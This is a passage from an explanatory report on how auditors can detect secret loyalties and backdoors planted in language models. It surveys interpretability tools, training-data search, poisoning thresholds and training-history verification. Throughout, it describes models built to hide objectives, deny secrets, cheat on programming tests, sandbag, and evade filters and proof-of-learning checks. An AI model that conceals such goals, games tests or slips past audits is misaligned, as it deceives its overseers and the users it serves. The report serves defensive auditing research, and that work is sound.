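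### AuditBench: white-box tools in the hands of an AI investigator

AuditBench allows a larger comparison because Sheshadri and colleagues also tested white-box tools. They gave their AI investigator one of these tools at a time, alongside ordinary chat. The benchmark's 56 models include four versions of each hidden behavior. The investigator, a small Anthropic model called Claude Haiku 4.5, audited every model 16 times with each set of tools.

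The five white-box tools included a sparse autoencoder and the logit lens, which shows which words the model would choose if its calculation stopped at an intermediate layer. A third was an activation oracle, a language model that describes another model's activations in ordinary sentences. The other two were forms of steering, which adds a chosen pattern to the activations while the model writes. One form took its pattern from the difference between honest and dishonest answers, and the other from the difference between confessions and normal replies.

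None of these tools matched the best black-box tool, which had a 58.0% success rate. Whether they improved on plain chat depended on how the researchers had made the model.

| How the model learned the behavior | Training against confession | Average effect of adding a white-box tool to chat |
|---|---|---|
| From documents describing it | Less effective | Success rises from 40.2% to 46.9% |
| From example conversations | Less effective | Changes by less than one percentage point |
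| From documents describing it | More effective | Falls by 3.5 points |
| From example conversations | More effective | Falls by 3.8 points |

The gain appears only in the first row, where the models were already the easiest to audit. A real auditor doesn't know which row a suspect model belongs to, and someone planting a loyalty has good reason to choose one that is harder to audit.

Tools that use a model's internals helped more in some cases than they did on average. One behavior was skepticism about AI regulation, which appeared only when a conversation turned to specific legislation. In one model with this behavior, the investigator identified it in one of 16 runs by chatting. With the sparse autoencoder it succeeded in eight, because the tool brought up features about regulation and criticism of government, and the investigator then asked about those subjects. It succeeded in 14 with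 the activation oracle, but in 15 with each of two black-box tools. Sheshadri and colleagues had used this model while developing their tools, which may have improved the results for all the tools.

None of the white-box tools helped the investigator with the model that praises only Anthropic's researchers, although a black-box tool exposed it in nearly every run. That model is a better stand-in for a secret loyalty than the one that is skeptical of regulation, because it treats some people differently from others.

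Sheshadri and colleagues examined why good evidence often failed to produce a correct answer. Sometimes the investigator didn't understand what the evidence meant. In a model that cheated on programming tests, the sparse autoencoder showed features related to programming competition formats, but the investigator asked only generic questions about puzzles and code. In other cases the tool was misleading. Honesty steering cut the overall success rate from 35.5% to 22.3% because the steered models confessed to faults they didn't have, which the investigator then looked for.

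The investigator is therefore partly to blame, and the models of late 2026 are far more capable than Haiku 4.5. Sheshadri and colleagues thought that better agents might narrow the gap. But *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, still reports that tools such as activation oracles give these agents no clear gains. The survey nonetheless expresses hope that a model would find it hard to hide deception from an agent that can use many different tools well.

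*Would this change your answer?* (2026) warns that results from experiments with planted behaviors can vary significantly with how researchers trained the model, and that a tool that works in these experiments may not work on behavior that arises naturally. The concern about natural behavior is less serious here than in most AI safety research, because secret loyalties are also planted on purpose. The concern about training is just as serious, because the culprit might use a different method from the researchers or start much earlier in training.

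### Secrets that the model isn't using

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, found a reason why looking inside a model can help less than expected. They built models that use a piece of knowledge but deny having it. One gives hints about a secret word, another follows a coded instruction in its prompt, and a third answers as though it knows the user's gender. A smaller AI model acted as the auditor and tried to guess the secret from a single exchange and whatever a given technique had revealed.

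When the auditor tried to make the model reveal its secret directly, black-box techniques did best in all three cases. The auditor exposed the coded instruction and the user's gender more than 90% of the time by writing the opening of the model's reply or having the model write the user's messages. No technique did well with the secret word. White-box tools also improved the auditor's guesses about the instruction and the gender, but less than the black-box techniques did.

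Cywiński and colleagues explain this by noting that a model can refuse to answer without drawing on its secret, which leaves little trace of the secret in the activations. In ordinary conversations, where the model was using the secret to write its answers, the sparse autoencoder and the logit lens significantly improved the auditor's guesses in most cases. The same tools gave almost no help when the researchers applied them to the original models, which had no secrets, so the improvement came from traces of the secret in the activations.

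For the minister's assistant, this means that an auditor should read the activations while the assistant summarizes a critical inspection, not while it answers questions about whom it serves. The auditor still has to find a situation that triggers the loyalty. If the assistant protects its minister only in the week before an election, its activations on an ordinary briefing may look normal.

An earlier draft of the study reported much better white-box results for the secret word. Cywiński and colleagues later concluded that their training data had been too uniform, which made the secret unnaturally visible in the activations. The better results did not hold with more realistic data. Anyone reading that a white-box tool found a planted loyalty should therefore ask how the researchers planted it.

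These results undermine the assumption that an auditor with limited time will find more by examining a model's internals. They don't show that an auditor is better off without the weights, because both studies compared one tool with another, and an auditor with white-box access can use all of them. An auditor who has to negotiate for access might reasonably ask first for control over the chat format, which the best black-box techniques require.

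### Tools that need an example of the loyalty

To train a probe to recognize loyal behavior, an auditor needs examples of the model acting loyally and examples of it not doing so. If the loyalty is narrow, an auditor who has examples of the first kind has already found it. The probe can still help measure how often the loyalty activates in real use or check whether the developer has removed it.

*Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) gets partly around this by comparing the suspect model with others. The method starts from features of a panel of reference models, and uses neutral text to work out how well these features predict the suspect's activations. If *h* is the suspect's actual activations and *Dz* is the prediction, the auditor studies what is left over:

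*r* = *h* − *Dz*.

Anything peculiar to the suspect model should end up in *r*. The researchers planted three objectives in each of two models, including promoting an invented dessert brand. In the leftover activations, they found features that were on average 5 to 22 times as active when the model pursued its objective as in control answers. Suppressing these features strongly enough reduced the behavior from 100% of answers to none, without changing the controls.

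This result provides causal evidence that questioning cannot. But the researchers found the features using prompts that brought out each objective, and they could write those prompts because they already knew the objectives. The comparison also requires reference models that don't share the loyalty. An auditor of the minister's assistant could use other companies' models, provided the same culprit hadn't tampered with those too.

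Auditors can also avoid the need for examples by looking for something more general, such as dishonesty. The steering results in AuditBench are not encouraging for this approach, and the model may not represent its own behavior as dishonest. *Auditing games for sandbagging*, which studies models that deliberately do badly on tests, raises the possibility that a real sandbagging model would not represent its poor performance as deliberate. Likewise, the assistant might have no internal representation of "I am secretly loyal to the minister". It might simply rate the minister's mistakes as less important than other people's, in which case an auditor who searched for features about deception would find none.

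An auditor with an earlier checkpoint can instead compare it with the current model to find what changed. Sheshadri and colleagues cite work in which an AI agent compared a model's activations before and after fine-tuning, and inferred the subject of the fine-tuning significantly more accurately than agents that relied on prompting. Because this method needs no examples of the loyalty, it is more promising than a probe when the auditor has no particular loyalty in mind. Sheshadri and colleagues caution that narrow fine-tuning changes only a small and readable part of what a model represents. A loyalty that the model learned gradually, along with everything else, might produce more diffuse changes.

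### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

No practical test can detect some backdoors, even if it uses every weight. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved this in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* for a simple classifier that approves or refuses loan applications, which a bank pays an outside firm to train. The firm keeps a secret key and returns a classifier that works well. With the key, the firm can flip the decision on any application by changing the application very slightly.

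"Undetectable" has an exact meaning here. Let *h* be a classifier from the honest training procedure and *h′* one from the dishonest procedure. A test *T* examines a classifier and returns 1 if it finds it suspicious. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every test that runs in polynomial time (roughly, every test that stays practical as the problem grows), the difference

|Pr[*T*(*h′*) = 1] − Pr[*T*(*h*) = 1]|

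is negligible, meaning that it shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/*n* as the size *n* of the problem grows. Such a test accuses honest and dishonest classifiers almost equally often, so its accusations carry no information.

For auditors who can only send queries, the result holds for every training procedure, assuming that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and much of cryptography depends on them. Without the key, nobody can feasibly find even one input on which the tampered classifier differs from the original.

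The result for auditors who have the weights is much narrower. Goldwasser and colleagues proved it for two procedures that train networks with a single hidden layer, in which the first set of weights consists of random numbers that training never adjusts. The proof also depends on stronger assumptions. For one type of network, it must be hard to find short vectors in a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. For the other, it must be hard to find a group of mutually connected points hidden in a random graph. If these assumptions hold, having the weights and all the training data doesn't help the auditor, because the dishonest firm has followed the prescribed procedure on the prescribed data and tampered only with the random numbers.

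A language model is very different from such a classifier because it has many layers, and training adjusts the weights in all of them. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their construction as a proof of concept and leave open whether a backdoor hidden from white-box auditors would survive such training. They show that the more general type of backdoor, which is hidden from queries, can survive it, but they don't claim that an auditor with the weights would miss it.

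The theorem also has little bearing on most of the loyalties an auditor would worry about. A backdoor that is undetectable in this sense must almost never activate on ordinary inputs, because otherwise a test could detect the difference. An assistant that softens bad news about its minister every week fails that condition. The loyalty in the Qwen models was much narrower, but anyone who knew the right kind of user to imitate could activate it without a key. The theorem best fits a loyalty activated by a secret password, where it rules out any general guarantee that auditors with the weights will find the loyalty.

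Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the client could supply the random numbers, or that several servers could generate them together, in which case the numbers can be trusted as long as one server is honest. The client would also need proof that the firm used those numbers and trained the model as agreed. The researchers think this could work when the firm provides only computing power, but would be much harder when the client also relies on the firm's expertise, as nearly every customer of an AI company does.

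## Can an auditor find the loyalty in the training data?

Whoever plants a loyalty usually has to put it into training examples, so an auditor can look for those examples directly. In Anthropic's auditing game, the successful teams broke through when they found the documents that described the secret. A single example can reveal the principal, the activation condition and the behavior, which an auditor would otherwise have to guess. If a training conversation shows an assistant dropping a minister's name from a report on overspending, a reader can identify all three without technical expertise.

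The loyalty is hard to find because a large model's training data runs to trillions of words. Software has to do nearly all the reading, and the auditor has to decide what it should search for.

### Searching by name and by meaning

Keyword search takes the fewest resources of any method. An auditor who suspects the minister lists every form the name might take, including initials, job titles, misspellings, spellings in other alphabets and social media handles. Software returns every document that contains one of them. The auditor then removes duplicates, groups the rest by origin and date, and reads some of each group. Ten thousand newspaper articles about a minister are normal, but 400 sample conversations about the minister in a collection otherwise devoted to cooking would need an explanation.

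A keyword search misses any document that describes the minister without using a listed name. Semantic search covers part of that gap. A model converts each document into a list of numbers, arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The auditor's query goes through the same conversion, and the software ranks the documents by how closely their lists *d* point in the same direction as the query's list *q*:

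similarity(*q*, *d*) = *q·d* / (|*q*| |*d*|).

The query can describe conduct instead of a person, for example "an assistant leaves an official out of a list of people responsible for overspending". This works well if the incriminating documents discuss the conduct openly, as they did in Anthropic's game. If they only resemble ordinary briefings, the search will return many harmless documents.

Either way, the auditor should run the same search for other ministers of similar rank. One example in which an assistant leaves out the minister's name may just be a clumsy summary, but clumsy summarizing would not easily explain forty such examples for this minister and none for four others.

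### A language model as the reader

An auditor who doesn't suspect loyalty to anyone in particular can ask a language model to rate the training examples. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* includes a small test of this. Lamerton and Roger mixed poisoned conversations, designed to create the loyalty, into a large set of real users' chats. They took 100 random transcripts from each mix and had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate each transcript from 1 to 5 on "how concerning it is as training data". The instruction didn't mention a politician or a loyalty.

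The table shows what happened with the transcripts that scored 5. Its expected numbers and confidence intervals are calculated from the reported figures.

| Poisoned share of the mix | Poisoned transcripts expected among 100 | Transcripts rated 5 | Of these, poisoned | 95% confidence interval for the poisoned share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 12 or 13 | 7 | 5 (71%) | 36–92% |
| 6.25% | 6 | 5 | 3 (60%) | 23–88% |
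| 3.125% | 3 | 3 | 1 (33%) | 6–79% |

This is a good result for such a simple method. In the most diluted mix, 1 in 32 transcripts was poisoned, compared with one in three of those given the top rating. But the counts are tiny. The intervals overlap so much that the decline from 71% to 33% could be chance, and a single different rating in the last row could have changed the result to 0% or 50%.

The percentages also measure only precision, the share of flagged transcripts that were poisoned. An auditor who wants to clear a model needs recall, the share of poisoned transcripts that the monitor flagged. If each sample contained the expected number of poisoned transcripts, the monitor gave its top rating to between a third and a half of them. That is a rough guess from nine hits in total, but it suggests the monitor gave many poisoned transcripts a lower rating.

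Lamerton and Roger argue that this doesn't matter much, because finding one poisoned transcript should trigger a full investigation. In an earlier post with the same title, they describe the one from the most diluted mix, in which the assistant gives a user practical guidance for political violence. They say such a transcript has no innocent explanation in post-training data. The two false alarms were sexually or otherwise explicit chats from ordinary users, which a human reviewer could easily tell apart from the poisoned one.

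That seems right for data as blatant as theirs. The data behind the minister's assistant might consist of polite summaries that are each a little too favorable, and a monitor asked whether they are concerning would probably rate all of them 1. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested detection on less conspicuous material, in an attack meant to extract private data rather than create a loyalty. The poisoned examples looked like ordinary, relevant training pairs. Three anomaly detectors and a language-model judge did badly, and most configurations found no poisoned examples. The best configuration missed most of them and had an F1 score of 0.378. F1 is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), where *P* is precision and *R* is recall.

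An auditor can estimate the recall of a search by planting known examples in a copy of the data and counting how many the search finds. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that developers use a similar test to detect tampering with a data filter. If a search finds all of 100 planted examples, the auditor can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 3% of examples like those. This bound may not apply to the real examples, because whoever planted them may have written something quite different.

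### How few documents can be enough

Poisoned transcripts were easy to sample even in the most diluted mix Lamerton and Roger tested. With a poisoned share of 3.125%, 100 random transcripts have a 96% chance of including at least one that is poisoned. But simple backdoors can require a far smaller share.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch. The backdoor they tested made a model produce gibberish after a fixed trigger. It worked at every size with 250 poisoned documents, although the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest; 100 were not enough. For the 13-billion-weight models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens (words and word fragments).

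That is about 1/20,000 of the smallest share that Lamerton and Roger tested. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because one is a share of pretraining tokens and the other is a share of fine-tuning conversations. But Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned existing models. The absolute number of poisoned examples largely determined whether the attack succeeded, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000. A larger dataset is therefore harder for an auditor to search, but the attacker doesn't have to put more poisoned examples in it.

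A loyalty probably takes more than 250 documents to train. Producing gibberish after a trigger is about as simple as a hidden behavior can be, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive realistic post-training. Lamerton and Roger compared the two kinds of behavior more directly by training the same 7-billion-weight model to have either a fixed-trigger backdoor or the loyalty. The backdoor worked every time after fewer than 900 training examples, whereas the loyalty took the full file of about 60,000 conversations and then worked around 70% of the time.

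Kwon argues in *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* that a backdoor has to link a pattern to a response, while a broad loyalty has to carry over to situations that the examples never covered. If this takes much more data, filters have more chances to catch some of it. A reader objected in the comments that a capable model has already learned what the Chinese Communist Party is, what it wants and how a secret supporter would behave, so nobody needs to teach it this. Kwon accepted that the original wording was imprecise, but still thinks a general disposition is harder to plant than a link between a trigger and a response. How much harder is an open question, which matters to auditors because it determines how many documents they are looking for.

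### What an excellent filter lets through

Banerjee and Aarne use the 250-document result to calculate how accurate a developer's filter would have to be. They assume 250 documents of 1,150 tokens each, or about 287,000 poisoned tokens. They then imagine a model with 5 trillion weights, trained on 20 tokens per weight, which makes 100 trillion tokens. If a filter catches a share *r* of the poisoned text, the raw data has to contain

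287,500 / (1 − *r*)

poisoned tokens before enough gets through.

| Share of poisoned text the filter catches | Poisoned tokens in the raw data | Share of 100 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 29 million | 0.000029% |
| 99.9% | 287 million | 0.00029% |

Poisoning less than three millionths of the raw data would still get enough poisoned documents past a filter that misses only one in a thousand of them. Banerjee and Aarne conclude that even extraordinarily accurate filters are not sufficient.

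These numbers rest on several assumptions. The imagined model is nearly 400 times as large as the largest one that Souly and colleagues trained, and nobody has shown that 250 documents would be enough for it. The assumed average document length is lower than the 1,680 tokens that Souly and colleagues give, though using their figure raises the totals by only about half. The assumption that each poisoned document has the same independent chance of getting past the filter is more doubtful, because documents written for one purpose tend to resemble each other. A real filter might therefore catch nearly all of them or nearly none. The calculation is also for a simple backdoor, so a loyalty that needs 100 times as many documents would need 100 times as much poisoned text in the raw data.

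Banerjee and Aarne also assume that the filter never removes an innocent document, and they point out that this is unrealistic. For an auditor, it is the assumption that matters most. Imagine a collection of a billion documents, 250 of them poisoned, and a filter that catches 99% of poisoned documents and wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent ones. It correctly flags about 250 documents (247.5 on average) and wrongly flags about a million. By Bayes' theorem, with π as the poisoned share and *f* as the rate of false alarms, the chance that a flagged document is poisoned is

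*r*π / (*r*π + *f*(1 − π)) ≈ 0.025%,

or about 1 in 4,000. At one minute per document, reading all the flagged ones would take a single person around eight years. If the loyalty had required 60,000 documents, as in Lamerton and Roger's experiment, the figure would be 1 in 18, and a reviewer would probably find one before lunch.

A second filter with the same error rates would help a lot if its mistakes were independent of the first filter's, leaving about 245 poisoned documents among 1,000 innocent ones. In practice, the satire, crime fiction and angry political posts that one filter misclassifies will often be misclassified by the other.

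Knowing the principal helps more. Suppose the minister's name appears in 40,000 of the billion documents, including all 250 poisoned ones. If the auditor searches for the name first and applies the same filter only to the results, the filter flags about 250 poisoned documents and 40 innocent ones. About six out of seven flags are now correct, even though the filter is no better than before.

Kwon's list of plausible principals is finite, so an auditor without a suspect can also repeat the search for 200 names and compare the totals. If each name appears in 40,000 documents, an innocent name produces about 40 flags and the minister's name nearly 290. Real flag counts would vary much more between names, because a politician in a scandal attracts more alarming text than a quiet one, so the auditor would have to compare people with similar press coverage. The method fails completely if the poisoned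 documents never name the minister.

### Tracing a behavior back to its examples

Data attribution starts from the model's output instead of a search term. Suppose the assistant has written a briefing that leaves out the minister, and the auditor wants to know which training examples made it do so. For any text, the auditor can calculate a gradient, which here shows how a small change in each of the model's weights would affect its ability to predict that text. Training on an example moves the weights in the direction that makes the example easier to predict. If the same movement also makes the suspicious briefing easier to predict, the two gradients point in similar directions. The simplest attribution score for an example *e* and an output *o* is therefore

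score(*e*, *o*) = *g*(*e*)·*g*(*o*),

where *g* is the gradient for each text. The auditor calculates this for every example, ranks the results and reads those at the top.

The method can find examples that don't resemble the output. *LoRIF* (2026) gives a case from OLMo-3-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights. Two gradient-based methods ranked one training conversation as the most influential example for many different queries, but a search by text similarity did not retrieve it. In that conversation, a user asked for a hateful monologue framed as fiction from an alternate reality. The assistant reasoned about safety, added a disclaimer and then wrote it anyway. The researchers looked specifically for examples where the methods disagreed, so the case shows that text search can miss influential examples but doesn't show how often that happens.

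Attribution requires extensive access from the developer, because the auditor needs the weights as well as the data. Each gradient has as many numbers as the model has weights, so with billions of examples the auditor has to use compressed approximations. The auditor also needs an output to start from. An auditor who has never seen the assistant protect the minister could write a briefing that does so, write the same briefing about another minister, and look for examples that favor only the first. This method would need testing on models with a known loyalty before anyone relied on it.

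Banerjee and Aarne list a related question among the most important open problems in data auditing: whether a defender who already knows which hidden behavior to look for can reliably find the examples responsible. They expect this to be easier than filtering for every kind of poison, because the number of catastrophic behaviors may be small.

### Harmless-looking data and where it came from

Some training data can give a model a trait even though every item in the data looks harmless. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) had machine-learning researchers read data sets and predict a side effect of training on them. The researchers were right in 63% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing. A leading language model was right in 86% on the same data sets, so an auditor should probably use a model for this kind of reading. But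 that accuracy is still far below what an auditor needs when searching a billion documents.

An auditor therefore also needs provenance records, which show where each item came from. Banerjee and Aarne recommend recording a stable address and the time of collection for web text, and the name of the model for text written by AI. They also want developers to log every change to a data set. With these records, an auditor can question why an item is there even if nothing is wrong with its wording. If 3,000 bland summaries of council meetings have no recorded source, or come from a model that nobody at the company can identify, the auditor has a reason to investigate them.

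The records also let an auditor examine data from different stages of training together. According to *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, poisoned data split between pretraining and post-training may look harmless at each stage. An auditor who receives only the post-training data could therefore read all of it and still miss the problem.

In a research note for Forethought, Davidson counts complete, tamper-proof tracking of the training data as part of the best available defense. He also thinks companies should track and check the origin of data generated midway through training before adding it. He considers audits without such tracking a temporary measure at most. Kwon thinks most leading AI companies are closer to this weaker position. That makes questioning the model more than a fallback. Kwon notes that in one experiment with harmless-looking data, direct questioning of the model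 had some success where even a judge told exactly what to look for in the data had failed.

### What "the data" has to include

A developer could give an auditor every pretraining document and still leave out the material most likely to contain a loyalty, because much of what shapes an assistant's character comes after pretraining. Some of that material isn't text that anyone would think to search.

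| Material | What it is | What the auditor of the minister's assistant needs |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data | Examples written by an AI model | The examples, the instructions given to that model, and the model itself |
| Preference data | Pairs of replies, with a rater's choice of the better one | Both replies, the choice, and a code that shows which choices came from the same rater |
| Reward models | AI models that score replies during training | The reward model, so that the auditor can test it |
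| Reinforcement-learning tasks | Exercises that the model attempts, with a rule for grading its attempts | The tasks and the grading rules or code |
| Removed material | Everything that filters or staff took out | The removed items and the reason for each removal |

Searching the text of preference data may not reveal a loyalty, because the bias can be in which replies the raters chose. Both replies in a pair could be acceptable summaries of a critical inspection. The choices would still be biased if raters picked the gentler summary in 70% of pairs about a particular minister and in 50% of pairs about everyone else. No single pair would look wrong, so the auditor has to compare the rates.

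An auditor can test a reward model much as they would test the assistant, though they can't search it for a name. They give it the same briefing five times, changing only the minister's name, and compare the scores. This is easier than testing the assistant because the reward model returns a number, so small differences show up without hundreds of repetitions. For reinforcement-learning tasks, the auditor has to read the grading rule as well as the task, because an ordinary task can have a rule that rewards the wrong thing.

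The list should include the model that wrote the synthetic data, because Banerjee and Aarne warn that it may have a hidden loyalty itself. An auditor who finds nothing in its examples would still want to test it. The list should also include any written principles that a model uses to judge replies during training, because Kwon points out that altering these might plant a loyalty without any poisoned examples.

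Removed material may be the best place to search. In the example with a billion documents, the raw data would have to contain 25,000 poisoned documents for 250 to get past a filter that catches 99% of them. The other 24,750 would be among the rejects, together with about a million innocent documents. One reject in 41 would be poisoned, compared with one in four million documents in the data that the developer actually used. The rejects can also show whether somebody removed too much. If a filter deleted most of the unfavorable articles about the minister, the remaining data would make the minister seem unusually well regarded, but nothing in it would look suspicious.

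### Samples and search rights

The teams in Anthropic's game worked with a sample of the training data that contained the incriminating documents. In a real audit, the developer might choose the sample. A guilty developer would leave those documents out, and everything it did provide could be genuine. An auditor who finds nothing in such a sample learns almost nothing about whether the company's leadership planted a loyalty, though the search may still help against an outsider's attack that the developer also wants to find.

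Letting the auditor draw the sample at random fixes the bias but not the numbers. If *k* of *N* documents are poisoned, a random sample of *s* documents contains at least one with probability

1 − (1 − *k*/*N*)^*s*.

If 250 of a billion documents are poisoned, a random sample of 10,000 has a 0.25% chance of including one, and a sample of a million has only a 22% chance. The auditor would need to sample about 12 million documents for a 95% chance, and would then have to recognize a poisoned document among them. Random samples are much more useful for post-training data, which is smaller and may contain a larger share of documents related to the loyalty. In Lamerton and Roger's most diluted mix, 100 conversations were enough.

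The auditor needs the right to search all of the pretraining data. They should be able to write their own queries, change them after seeing the results, and get the matching texts along with their number and origin. They should also be able to choose the model that rates the documents, since a developer's own monitor could share the loyalty. This assumes that the data being searched is the data the developer trained on, which only other records can establish.

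The right to search the training data would be of little use to an auditor without computing power. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token, and reading takes two. A rating model with 1% as many weights as the audited model could therefore read the whole collection using about 0.3% of the computing power used in pretraining. A large developer could easily afford this, but for the 5-trillion-weight model in Banerjee and Aarne's calculation, it would take about 10²⁵ operations, which would probably cost an outside auditor millions of dollars. Unless the developer pays for the computing, the auditor will have to narrow the collection with keyword and semantic searches first, and will miss anything those searches don't find.

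## Can an auditor reconstruct how the model was trained?

Searching the training data is useful only if that data really produced the model. To check this, an auditor needs the developer's records. Davidson and colleagues suggest asking for the code for the training algorithms, the code that generated training data, the detailed history of changes to that code, and logs of other relevant activity, which could cover researchers' own machines and the written reasoning of AI systems that help build the model. They expect that creating a loyalty may take very specific techniques, which would be much easier to detect with full details of the code and data.

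| Record | What it might reveal about the minister's assistant | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Training code and settings | A data source that appears in no inventory, or extra weight on documents about one person | The list of files that the training run opened |
| Data-generating code | An instruction to go easy on the minister | The number and wording of the examples in the data set |
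| Change history | Who added that instruction, who approved it, and whether somebody removed it a week later | Messages, access logs and interviews with staff |
| Activity logs | A training job with no stated purpose | The dates on the checkpoints and the bill for computing power |

The last column matters most, because an insider can falsify one record more easily than several that have to agree. Suppose the logs show that a script wrote 50,000 example conversations on March 3, but the training run opened a file containing 53,000. The storage log shows that one account added the other 3,000 on March 9, so the auditor asks the account's owner why. Most such gaps will have ordinary explanations, because companies keep untidy records.

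These comparisons work better when different people keep the records. Davidson and colleagues recommend splitting development between teams, so that the people who write the model specification don't also turn it into training data or run the training. One engineer would then control only part of the evidence. A chief executive might control all of it, so the auditor also needs records from outside the company, such as a cloud provider's invoices. Companies may be reluctant to keep complete logs, partly because a court could demand them as evidence.

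### Re-running parts of the training

Even if all these documents agree, the training they describe may not have produced the released weights. Repeating the training would test this, but it takes as much computation as the original run. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed a test that takes less computation, originally meant to help a company prove it had trained a model that somebody else claimed.

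Training proceeds in steps, each of which adjusts the weights using one batch of examples. In this scheme the developer saves a checkpoint every *k* steps, along with the settings, a list of the examples used in each step and a signature of those examples. A verifier loads one checkpoint, trains on the listed examples and sees whether the result matches the next checkpoint. If *W* is the saved checkpoint and *W′* the recomputed one, the verifier accepts when

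distance(*W*, *W′*) ≤ δ,

where δ is an allowance for small differences between machines. To save effort, the verifier re-runs only the largest changes, on the theory that forgeries involve unusually large jumps.

The scheme also requires that the starting weights either look random or come with a verified history of their own. An auditor should insist on this, because a loyalty that was already in the pretrained model would not show up in even a complete record of fine-tuning.

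Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, described an attack on the scheme within months. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, found that this attack worked only with settings that the verifier could change. But they also produced false histories of small image classifiers that passed the original check, using a fraction of the computation the earlier attack needed. The weak points were the fixed allowance δ and the predictable choice of which segments to re-run. An auditor can make the choice unpredictable by picking segments at random after the developer has handed over the records. The allowance is harder to fix, because a stricter one also rejects honest training. Fang and colleagues concluded that a provably robust version would require a better understanding of how deep learning optimizes.

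These papers are about a thief who wants to avoid the cost of training. The developer of a secretly loyal model is a stronger opponent because it knows the true training history and may be willing to pay for a convincing false one. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes this harder problem but does not solve it. One of its suggestions is that developers commit to their data and settings before training starts, when nobody can yet know which weights will result.

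### Does a checkpoint reflect the declared data?

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, turned that suggestion into a method. It uses a hash function *H*, which converts any file into a short fingerprint. Changing one character of the file gives an unrelated fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly find a second file with the same one. The developer computes a number from the whole data set,

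seed = *H*(*H*(*d*₁), *H*(*d*₂), …, *H*(*dₙ*), *r*),

where *d*₁ to *dₙ* are the examples and *r* is a small random number that the developer picks. This seed fixes the model's starting weights and the order of the examples. A developer who later deletes one embarrassing document from the declared data gets a completely different order, which the saved checkpoints won't fit.

To check the fit, the auditor uses the fact that models briefly remember what they have just read. Loss measures how badly a model predicts a text. For an example *d* and a checkpoint *W*, Choi and colleagues define

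memorization(*d*, *W*) = average loss on unseen text − loss on *d*.

This number tends to jump at the first checkpoint after the model trains on *d*, and then fades. The auditor can sample 1% of the declared examples and check whether the number jumps at the expected checkpoints. Together with the check on the data order, this takes about 1.3% as much computation as the original run, not counting any segments the auditor re-runs.

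Choi and colleagues tried the method on GPT-2, a small model with 124 million weights, and on published checkpoints from the Pythia family, where the memory effect was clearer in larger models. The method detected training histories that joined two different runs, histories with invented checkpoints, and segments where the developer had skipped some of the declared data.

The method that Choi and colleagues tested does much worse when the developer has added undeclared data, which is the case that matters most for a secret loyalty, because an auditor can't test a model's memory of documents that nobody has declared. When the researchers added 5% of undeclared computer code to one segment of the GPT-2 run, the memorization test did not detect it. The weights did change more than usual in that segment, and re-running the segment confirmed the problem. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a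 modest amount of extra data in a few segments would escape detection, and that their method can't yet detect inserted backdoors. In the poisoning experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 documents were enough to create a simple backdoor.

Re-running randomly chosen segments of the training can also miss a rare segment that contains undeclared data, just as a random sample of the data can miss a rare document. If 50 of 500 segments contain undeclared data, an auditor who re-runs five has a 41% chance of picking at least one of them. If only one segment does, the chance falls to 1%, and the auditor would have to re-run 475 segments for a 95% chance of picking it.

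### Why an honest re-run gives different weights

Even a re-run that includes the right segment may be inconclusive, because computers round their results. A machine that keeps three significant digits can get two different answers when it adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds from left to right, it rounds 100.4 to 100 twice and ends with 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8 and then 100.8, which rounds to 101. A graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that does most AI training, splits long sums into thousands of parts and combines them in an order that depends on the hardware. Two runs can therefore differ in their last digits after one step even if nobody tampered with either, and the difference grows as training continues.

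According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), careful settings can make training repeatable on one platform with one software release, but generally not across GPU designs or software versions. An auditor who wants an exact match may therefore need the developer's type of machine, and perhaps the developer's own machines. Relying on the developer in this way is awkward when the developer is a suspect. The auditor can accept an approximate match instead, but any tolerance for innocent numerical differences also leaves room for small deliberate changes.

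In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 1.6 billion weights so that anyone can repeat a step of its pretraining on an ordinary computer and get the same result to the last bit. They fixed the order of additions in every sum, computed each random number from the seed and its position, and kept the sequence of training text the same however many machines share the work. They also released the data, the code and a checkpoint every 100 steps, so that many volunteers can each verify a few steps.

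An auditor who can replay training exactly doesn't have to allow for numerical differences, so even one extra document in a re-run step should produce a mismatch. Exact replay makes training slower, because the chips can't add numbers in whatever order is fastest. The model in *OPEN-1B* is also about 600 times smaller than one with a trillion weights. *OPEN-1B* shows that training can be reproducible, but an auditor can't apply its method to a model that the developer trained in the usual way.

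Other researchers try to tolerate the noise. *OVIG* (2026) compares the gradients from the original run and the re-run, and sets how far they may differ based on measured differences between honest runs.

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a method of recording every training update and re-running a few at random. For each update, the developer's system stores fingerprints of the batch and of the weights before and after. The weights after one update must match the weights before the next, so nobody can simply insert an unrecorded update between them. An auditor can also ask whether a particular document was used in training. In tests on models with up to 2 billion weights, the method made training at most 19% slower and used at most 11% more memory.

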